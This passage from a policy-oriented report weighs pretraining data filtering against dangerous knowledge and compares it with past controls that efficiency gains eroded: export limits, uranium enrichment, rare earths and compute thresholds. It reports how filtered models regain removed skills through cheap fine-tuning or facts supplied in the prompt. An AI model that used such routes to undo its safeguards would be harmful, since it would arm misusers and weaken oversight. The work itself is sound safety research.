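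These scores were a poor guide to how well a filter would work. When Chen and colleagues added the more compute-intensive classifier as a second check, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on the unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used for testing.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) limited the compute needed for filtering by using a list of suspicious words. They removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that the list flagged, including a good deal of harmless biology. For the last stage of training, they also tried keeping flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless, which reduced the share removed from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

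Lowering a filter's threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that a threshold catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. The developer misses 50 dangerous documents and loses 9,990 harmless ones. A lower threshold might catch 99% of the dangerous documents but flag 5% of the harmless ones. This would leave only 10 dangerous documents in the data but remove 49,950 harmless ones, many of them probably on neighbouring subjects such as vaccines.

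Removing smaller pieces of text preserves more harmless knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested the filtering of individual tokens. It aimed to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. For example, an article about growing vegetables would lose a mention of salmonella but keep the rest. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces them. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

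### How much knowledge filtering prevents

Anthropic's filter had a small effect. Chen and colleagues report that it cut performance on multiple-choice questions about weapons by 33%, but that figure measures the drop in the model's lead over random guessing. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%. Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, so there was not much to remove. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

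Filtering had more dangerous knowledge to remove in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, stopping when the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a public test of weapons-related biology knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so the researchers also used a stricter version in which the model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter version, and filtering caused no clear damage to their general abilities.

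Rathi and Radford express their result as a compute slowdown. They estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach a filtered model's loss on medical text. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, they estimate that an unfiltered model would have needed one seven-thousandth of the compute used to train the token-filtered model and about one-thirtieth of the compute used to train the document-filtered model.

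If both models train on 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The token-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extrapolating the fitted line below the data. This makes the exact figure less certain than the large advantage of token filtering.

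The models' answers also suggest that they had learned very little medicine. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

### Learning from what the filter missed

Language models can learn from material that their developers thought they had excluded. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's training set was meant to be in English, but some English pages contained a sentence or two of French. The model picked up basic French from those sentences. If models become more sample-efficient, they could learn more from a few missed documents.

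In experiments so far, however, the compute slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, even though the classifier made mistakes at every size. But when Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

They also found that lowering the threshold to remove far more text remedies this. The extra filtering damages the model's other abilities, but larger models recover more of them from the remaining text. Sample efficiency helps filtering here, because a developer whose model learns more from each harmless document can tolerate losing more of them, and so can set a threshold that misses fewer dangerous ones.

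Even as the slowdown from filtering grows, larger filtered models still improve on the filtered subject, but more slowly than unfiltered models do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, and tested how well each ranked the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a large enough filtered model might still reach it.

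Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. They call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters.

### Working out what was removed

The protein study offers the best evidence on whether models can infer removed knowledge from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives. They fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap.

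Much of the lost skill therefore came back without any of the excluded data. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. Knowledge of particular virus families was harder to infer. When the researchers removed only some families, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the model could not infer the missing knowledge from data on the others. The filter's effect also varied a lot between viruses. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered model predicted best, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in ability to predict viral sequences.

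Hacking may be easier to infer than virology, because breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as many tasks. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain between versions. The scores do not show whether the remaining skill came from ordinary programming or from material that the filter missed.

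A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson could answer only after reading a particular abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when dangerous subjects come up, prevented this. But no defence the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

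This weakness matters less when the facts are easy to find, since someone who can look up the abstract could also read it. It matters more if models get better at combining many scattered sources or learning a whole method from a few pages. Filtering would then limit what a model remembers without limiting what it can do when given good sources.

### Regaining the skill from new data

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier such safeguards typically failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to the removed subject, and report substantial resistance throughout.

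That was still a small amount of computing, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can do a short run could afford a longer one, and think that good data may be the real obstacle. They trained on 305 million tokens, from two passes over 24,453 documents that other researchers had assembled. That collection and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

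For the protein models, data was no obstacle because most viral sequences are public. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing cost $47 to $79, not counting the work of finding the data. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become substantial for much larger models. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights. At these prices, filtering alone is a weak reason to release them if the removed data is public.

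In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make removed knowledge harder to relearn. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and trained on the rest as usual, but after every 50 steps they added one that pushed the model away from correctly predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one trained with DETER needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For a model about a ninth as large, the ratio was only 3. DETER only slightly worsened general text prediction.

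DETER raised the requirement from roughly one book's worth of text to twenty. The extra effort might stop a casual user, but not someone with a medical library.

### Why the results differ so much

The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little a model learned, whereas the other figures measure how hard a model is to retrain. These can differ greatly. In Rathi and Radford's retraining test, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 9 times as many tokens to recover as the document-filtered one, even though its compute slowdown had been more than 200 times larger. A model that has learned very little medicine can still learn it quickly, because it has already learned English and a good deal of biology.

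The tests of recovery also differ. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted the text of medical papers. A model might get better at predicting that text partly by learning how such papers are written. The unfiltered model that set the target had received no extra training on medical papers, so a retrained model could match it before learning as many facts. This may partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues report resistance over 305 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi find recovery within 0.10 million.

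Researchers also disagree about how the effort needed for recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Much of this disagreement comes from how much pretraining each group used. Rathi and Radford increased pretraining in step with model size, so they measured recovery in larger models against a larger total, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

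The table shows the effect. The language-model figures come from Glarou and Jaggi, who also used about 20 tokens per parameter. For the protein figures, the compute reported by Maiwald and colleagues was converted into tokens using the rule that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token.

| Model and method | Pretraining tokens | Tokens needed to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
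| Language, 113 million parameters, filtering | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Language, 1.03 billion, filtering | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Language, 113 million, DETER | 2.3 billion | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| Language, 1.03 billion, DETER | 20.6 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Protein, 150 million, filtering | 315 billion | 0.3–0.5 billion | 0.10–0.16% |
| Protein, 650 million, filtering | 315 billion | 1.1–1.2 billion | 0.33–0.37% |
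| Protein, 3 billion, filtering | 315 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

With filtering alone, the share for language models fell twelvefold while the number of tokens hardly changed. With DETER, the share fell even though the number of tokens rose fivefold. A falling share therefore does not show that a safeguard is weakening. The number of tokens is a better measure because it is what somebody would have to collect.

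Some of the disagreement remains after this correction, because the number of tokens rose with model size for protein models but stayed almost flat for filtered language models. Maiwald and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models having fallen further behind their unfiltered counterparts, even though they relearned faster at each step. The rise is clear up to 650 million parameters, but the range for the largest model is too wide to show whether it continued.

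None of these experiments tested better learning methods separately from larger models. Methods like those in the Slowrun contest help models learn as much as possible from small datasets, so they might reduce the number of tokens needed for recovery.

### When large models need less quality filtering

Developers filter text mainly to improve its quality, and they may have less reason to do so in future. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, keeping between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of many sizes on each version until further training stopped helping. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw text, mostly because they could still learn from pages the filters had removed.

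Large models could even learn from scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added new web pages with the words of each page in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters became better at predicting normal text. They attribute the improvement to related words that still appear together after shuffling, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the French capital. Removing only the most explicit phrases from dangerous documents may therefore leave some of the information in the remaining words. However, the experiment did not test dangerous knowledge, and the token-filtering results suggest that thorough removal still works.

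The finding partly reflects a shortage of data. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same tokens many times. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could become the best choice at around 10^30 computing operations, about 1.7 million times what Chinchilla used, so developers will probably keep filtering for quality for some time.

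Developers can also label poor text instead of removing it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that models trained on text of mixed quality, with each piece labelled for quality, did better than models trained on the best text alone. The advantage grew with compute. Labelling is a sensible way to handle clumsy writing, but it is a poor substitute for removing dangerous text. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on labelled harmful text still learns what it contains, and a user may find a way to extract it.

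If developers relax their quality filters, safety filtering will become harder. At present, a developer may discard 98% or 99% of the raw web for commercial reasons, which presumably removes some dangerous pages too. A developer that keeps everything would have to find and remove those pages deliberately, from a much larger and messier collection.

### Restricting hazardous biological data at its source

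The retraining results strengthen the case for controlling the data itself. If somebody with suitable data can undo a filter for less than $100, the filter's protection depends on how hard that data is to get. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that controls on their upper tiers of pathogen data could therefore make it safer to release biological models openly. The protein study partly supports this, since its models needed data from a virus family to predict that family well. It also implies that controlling data on a few families would do little to limit what models learn about the others.

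More than 100 researchers have endorsed the idea of such controls. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, as saying that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. Some developers therefore guess and voluntarily leave out viral data, but other people can fine-tune those models on the same data if it is still on the web. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, calls for research funders as well as governments to impose the restrictions.

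The proposed secure facilities would let approved researchers train models on the most sensitive data but not take away the resulting weights. England's OpenSAFELY already works similarly for health records, though not for large AI training runs. For data that researchers may download, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding hidden identifiers that would help trace a leak and decoy records that no legitimate user should need. They also suggest limiting how much each user can download, but better sample efficiency would weaken these limits, as it would other rules based on quantity.

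Restrictions can also slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the framework but asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This is reasonable, but it depends on officials recognising the outbreak quickly, and data released in an emergency would be hard to recall afterwards.

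### Curating data for good behaviour

Filtering training data is less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

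Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained chat models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with the stricter form of token filtering refused twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. This was probably because it only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar. A model trained on document-filtered text learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary requests too.

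Developers can also add examples of the behaviour they want. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

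This kind of lever does not depend on scarcity, since developers can write the material themselves. With better sample efficiency, they should need fewer examples, because each one would change the model more. The same is true for people with bad intentions, as the GPT-4o experiment with insecure code showed.

Getting the lesson to carry over to new situations is harder. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. Teaching false facts can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite thousands of biology papers with deliberate errors, then trained their filtered models on the result, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects further. This often raised their scores on the dangerous-knowledge test instead, perhaps because it made them more familiar with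 biology in general.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A few examples may therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour in a familiar test, but changing it elsewhere may take many more, or better-chosen ones.

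## Earlier controls tested by efficiency gains

Premise 4 of the erosion argument is that nobody can re-aim a data-based lever as fast as the need for data falls. Most of these levers are too new to have much of a record. But governments have spent decades trying to control other things that people later learned to make more cheaply or use less of, such as supercomputers, enriched uranium and rare metals. Their experience gives some idea of when a control can keep up with such changes.

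### Cloned faces and voices

Until the late 2010s, making a realistic fake video of someone required a lot of footage of that person. Strangers rarely had enough footage of a private person, so this requirement protected people in much the same way as a data-based lever, although nobody designed it as a control.

In *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019) report that the most realistic earlier systems needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, plus hours of computing, for each new face. Their system needed only a handful of frames, gave reasonable results from one, and could even animate painted portraits. Tucker and colleagues mention a system that used 32 frames, and call the amount of data needed a crucial factor in judging how easily people could misuse such technology.

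The saving came from first training the system on videos of other people. In each training round, the system received eight frames of one person and an outline of the face from another frame of the same video. One part summarised the person's appearance, and another used the summary and the outline to reconstruct the missing frame. A third scored how real the result looked. After many rounds with different speakers, the system needed only brief fine-tuning on a new face. The developers still needed a large collection of videos, but hardly any had to show the person they wanted to imitate.

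In January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a voice-cloning model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording after training on 60,000 hours of other people's speech. From then on, refusing to be recorded offered little protection to anyone who had already posted a short video of themselves speaking.

Lawmakers responded with rules on what people do with the fakes. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These rules don't depend on how much footage the faker needed.

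Rules on outputs suit fakes because a published fake is visible and its victim has a reason to complain. They would work less well against a model that privately explains how to make a virus more dangerous, because the first visible sign might be an outbreak. Tucker and colleagues point out that better sample efficiency can help defenders as well as attackers, so easier misuse does not always mean more harm.

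### American limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export powerful computers, which could help other countries design weapons or break codes. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit changed. From 1996 onward, the figures below apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia.

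| Year | Most powerful computer an exporter could ship without a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Without these increases, the rule would have covered ordinary office equipment, because most new desktop computers in 2004 reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

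Buyers could also get round the limit by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000) because clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, since staff without suitable software had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The controls may still have caused buyers some difficulty.

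The government sometimes raised the limits when technology had not forced it to. In 1996, it relaxed them based on a Stanford University study, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that such computers had become impossible to control. The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. According to IT World Canada, GAO later found that this "has not materialized" and that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a system. Computer makers also wanted higher limits so that they could sell more abroad. AI developers have a similar commercial interest in looser rules on data, so regulators should check claims that a lever has become useless.

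In 2006, officials replaced MTOPS altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula included simple operations that cheap chips had become very good at, and overstated the scientific ability of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave more weight to vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Exporters multiplied a vector computer's speed by 0.9 and any other machine's by 0.3, and needed a licence if the result exceeded 0.75 trillion operations per second. This meant a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion.

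The new metric restored a distinction that the old one had lost, but officials chose the limit partly because Chinese clusters had already made comparable computing power available abroad. They raised this limit too after an international agreement in December 2009, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

Officials could therefore adjust the control, though not easily. A 1997 law required the president to justify changes to Congress and then wait six months before raising one of the thresholds. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that a related provision still used a 500 MTOPS limit because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it.

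Export officials raised their limit, which freed sellers from paperwork but gave up control of machines the officials had once considered dangerous. A data threshold differs mainly in that a regulator would have to lower it to keep covering the same AI capability as sample efficiency improves. That would bring in smaller and smaller developers, and would probably meet more resistance.

The case is also encouraging for controls on specialised data. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that a supercomputer alone could not simulate nuclear explosions well, because the simulations also needed data and software based partly on real tests. Few countries had run such tests, and they kept the results secret, so the data remained scarce even after powerful computers had spread.

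### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons generally use uranium with at least 90%. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235, which is lighter, pass through slightly more easily. The plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit in 1945, according to Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

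A centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning the gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), compare this method with gaseous diffusion. A single diffusion stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.004, while a typical centrifuge multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.5. Going from natural to weapons-grade uranium means raising the ratio about 1,240-fold, which takes a minimum of nearly 1,800 diffusion stages but only 30 to 40 centrifuge stages.

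One standard unit of uranium enrichment takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity by diffusion and 50 with modern centrifuges, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Kemp estimates that by the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

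These gains took much longer to arrive than recent gains in AI. A physicist first separated isotopes in a centrifuge in 1934, and reliable designs followed in the 1950s. Commercial operators kept using diffusion for decades because they had already built the plants. According to the NRC's *Uranium enrichment process*, the last American diffusion plant shut down in May 2013.

Governments had time to adapt, and did so partly by restricting exports of centrifuges, components and designs. Under the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, members should withhold enrichment technology from any country that does not fully comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (EDAM (2012) reproduces the text). But Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a European enrichment company in the Netherlands, had copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s and taken them to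 Pakistan. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only modest technical and human resources. If Kemp is right, export controls on this technology no longer prevent a determined government from enriching uranium. But several countries with centrifuges, including Germany, Japan and Brazil, have never built a bomb. Kemp therefore recommends paying more attention to why governments want nuclear weapons.

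Inspection has also become harder. A diffusion plant uses 10,000 watts per square metre, but a centrifuge plant uses about 160, similar to a food-service building, so infrared satellites can't pick it out. The little gas it leaks can't be detected more than a few kilometres away. Even at a known site, operators could start turning reactor fuel into weapons material within days, which leaves little time for a political response.

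Wood, Glaser and Kemp therefore suggest watching the uranium more closely. Inspectors could track it from the factories that turn it into gas, and plants could store enriched uranium elsewhere in a form that operators cannot feed straight back into centrifuges. These measures have some chance of working because centrifuges reduced the electricity and space needed for a bomb but not the amount of uranium-235. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, which better weapon designs can lower but not eliminate.

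The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. In the IAEA glossary, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The World Nuclear Association's figures imply that producing that much uranium-235 takes about five tonnes of natural uranium, which inspectors can weigh and track.

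Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the agency's official figure is higher than the physical minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Even a control based on a physical minimum can therefore keep using an outdated number because updating it is expensive.

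Some uses of data have no comparable minimum, as AlphaZero showed by learning without human games. Learning facts about the world does have one, because the facts have to reach the model somehow. But uranium is also easier for inspectors to control because nobody can copy it, whereas one leaked dataset can supply everyone.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In 2010, China supplied more than 90% of the world's rare earths and sharply restricted exports. It cut off shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute, although Chinese officials denied imposing an embargo.

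*Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* treats the rare earth restrictions as close to a best case for an effective sanction, yet finds that adjustments by buyers and sellers kept the cost to Japan low. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that the restrictions set off technological changes in the foreign industries that used rare earths, which can be strong enough to leave those industries better off. For example, a manufacturer that redesigns a motor to use less of a metal keeps the saving after the shortage ends.

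China dropped its rare-earth export quotas in 2015, after the World Trade Organization ruled against them, but kept its position in the market. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, still put its share of world supply above 90%. On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China suspended exports of some rare-earth metals and magnets, according to HumanProgress. The metals included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong at high temperatures. Ostry (2026) still describes rare earths as a natural chokepoint, because mining and refining are concentrated in China and many uses lack good substitutes.

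Manufacturers can use a metal more efficiently and still depend on it. If each motor uses half as much of the metal but manufacturers make three times as many motors, total demand rises by half. Buyers also have less reason to pay for alternatives once normal supplies return. Developers could likewise remain dependent on data if they use gains in sample efficiency to build better models.

China's restrictions on rare earths also suggest that a data owner might weaken its own position by suddenly refusing all licences. If a publisher did this, developers would have a strong reason to invest in substitutes, and the publisher might find fewer customers when it changed its mind. But the comparison works only for data that developers need continually from a few sources, such as current news or new laboratory measurements. Factories need a continuing supply of rare earths because they use them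 up, whereas developers can reuse an archive they already have.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several AI laws apply extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

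Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of each operation by 2.8 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about two years and three months. Across the yearly estimates discussed earlier, the time for this drop ranges from less than seven months to more than ten years.

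The largest training runs are growing at the same time, so a fixed threshold also covers more of the leading models each year. It can become too broad for officials who want to watch only the few most advanced developers, and too narrow for those who want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

*Meek Models* argues that even a well-chosen threshold would eventually lose much of its value, because cheap models will approach the performance of expensive ones. It imagines two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training, enough for about 10^20 operations. One keeps spending $1,000 a year while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better algorithms and from hardware that gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. Their models' loss follows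 a scaling law, where C is the effective compute:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

Only the last term can shrink, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 30%. When that term is large, the richer developer gains a lot from extra spending. As shared progress shrinks the term for both developers, the same percentage cut lowers the loss by less. The table shows the gap in loss between the two developers, calculated from this formula.

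| Years since the start | Richer developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | About $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | About $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer's spending keeps growing exponentially. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. The paper calls the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which a few organisations have powerful models and regulators can concentrate on them.

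A small gap in loss may still matter a great deal in long tasks that a single mistake can ruin. *Meek Models* acknowledges this and adds that competitors in an adversarial setting may look for situations that a weaker model handles badly. It also leaves open whether its conclusion holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data, since these methods can go beyond predicting a fixed body of human text. Both have become much more important since the paper appeared in 2025.

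The paper's evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the best were rapidly closing the gap with the best models at any price. But the gap between models of different sizes, where size is a rough proxy for training compute, seemed constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues later found that some gains from better algorithms grow with scale, so the assumption that both developers benefit equally looks doubtful. The poorer developer may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

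The paper suggests regulating data as one alternative, but a threshold on the amount of training data would have the same weakness as a compute threshold.

Lawmakers have at least planned for change. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to change the threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a more efficient training method would not by itself reduce. But a revenue test would miss a small company or an individual with a dangerous model.

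### Why some controls lasted longer

The table compares the five cases.

| What people tried to control | Efficiency gain | How the control adapted | What replaced or supplemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of a person | From minutes of video to a few frames by 2019, and to seconds of speech by 2023 | It did not | Rules on publishing fakes |
| Powerful computers | Ordinary machines and clusters overtook successive limits within a few years | Officials raised the limit repeatedly | A new metric for a narrower class of machines |
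| Enrichment technology | About 50 times less electricity, over several decades | Exporters restricted components and designs | Inspection and tracking of uranium |
| Rare-earth exports | Buyers adjusted within a few years of 2010 | China dropped its quotas and later imposed new restrictions | Nothing, since China still dominates supply |
| Large training runs | Roughly threefold a year, with wide uncertainty | The EU can amend its threshold | Case-by-case designation and revenue tests |

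Speed explains less of this than premise 4 implies. Whether the authorities still had something scarce to control after the efficiency gain mattered more. American officials revised their computer limits almost every year around 2000 and still fell behind, because anyone could buy the parts for a cluster. Governments had decades to prepare for centrifuges, yet their controls failed to stop Pakistan, and later Iran and Libya, from obtaining the technology. China's hold on rare earths survived even though buyers adapted quickly.

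Uranium controls relied on the scarcity of the material itself, since a bomb still takes kilograms of it. Rare earth controls relied on the concentration of mining and refining capacity in one country. Officials controlling computers had only a shrinking class of specialised machines to restrict, and people who wanted to prevent fake videos had nothing comparable once a single photograph was enough to make one. A metric that officials can update is useful, but it cannot make an abundant input scarce.

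By this standard, a rule based on the total quantity of ordinary text resembles the computer limits, because text is widely available. Controls on new measurements of dangerous viruses are more like the controls on uranium, because few laboratories can produce them. But the virus-data controls would have to prevent every leak, which uranium inspectors don't have to do.

The cases also differ in who had to cooperate. China could restrict its own exports, while American computer controls worked poorly unless other manufacturing countries imposed similar limits. Japan once refused to match an American increase to 2,000 MTOPS and went only to 1,500. There are far more data owners than there ever were supercomputer makers, so a shared policy would be harder to arrange, except in narrow fields.

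Five cases cannot show how often efficiency gains defeat controls. These are well-known examples in which such a gain had already put a control under pressure or clearly might. A random sample would also include controls that nobody wrote about because they worked smoothly, and others that lapsed before efficiency became an issue. It is also hard to tell what would have happened without a control. Export limits that slowed a weapons programme by three years might look like a failure today, even if officials had hoped only for that delay.
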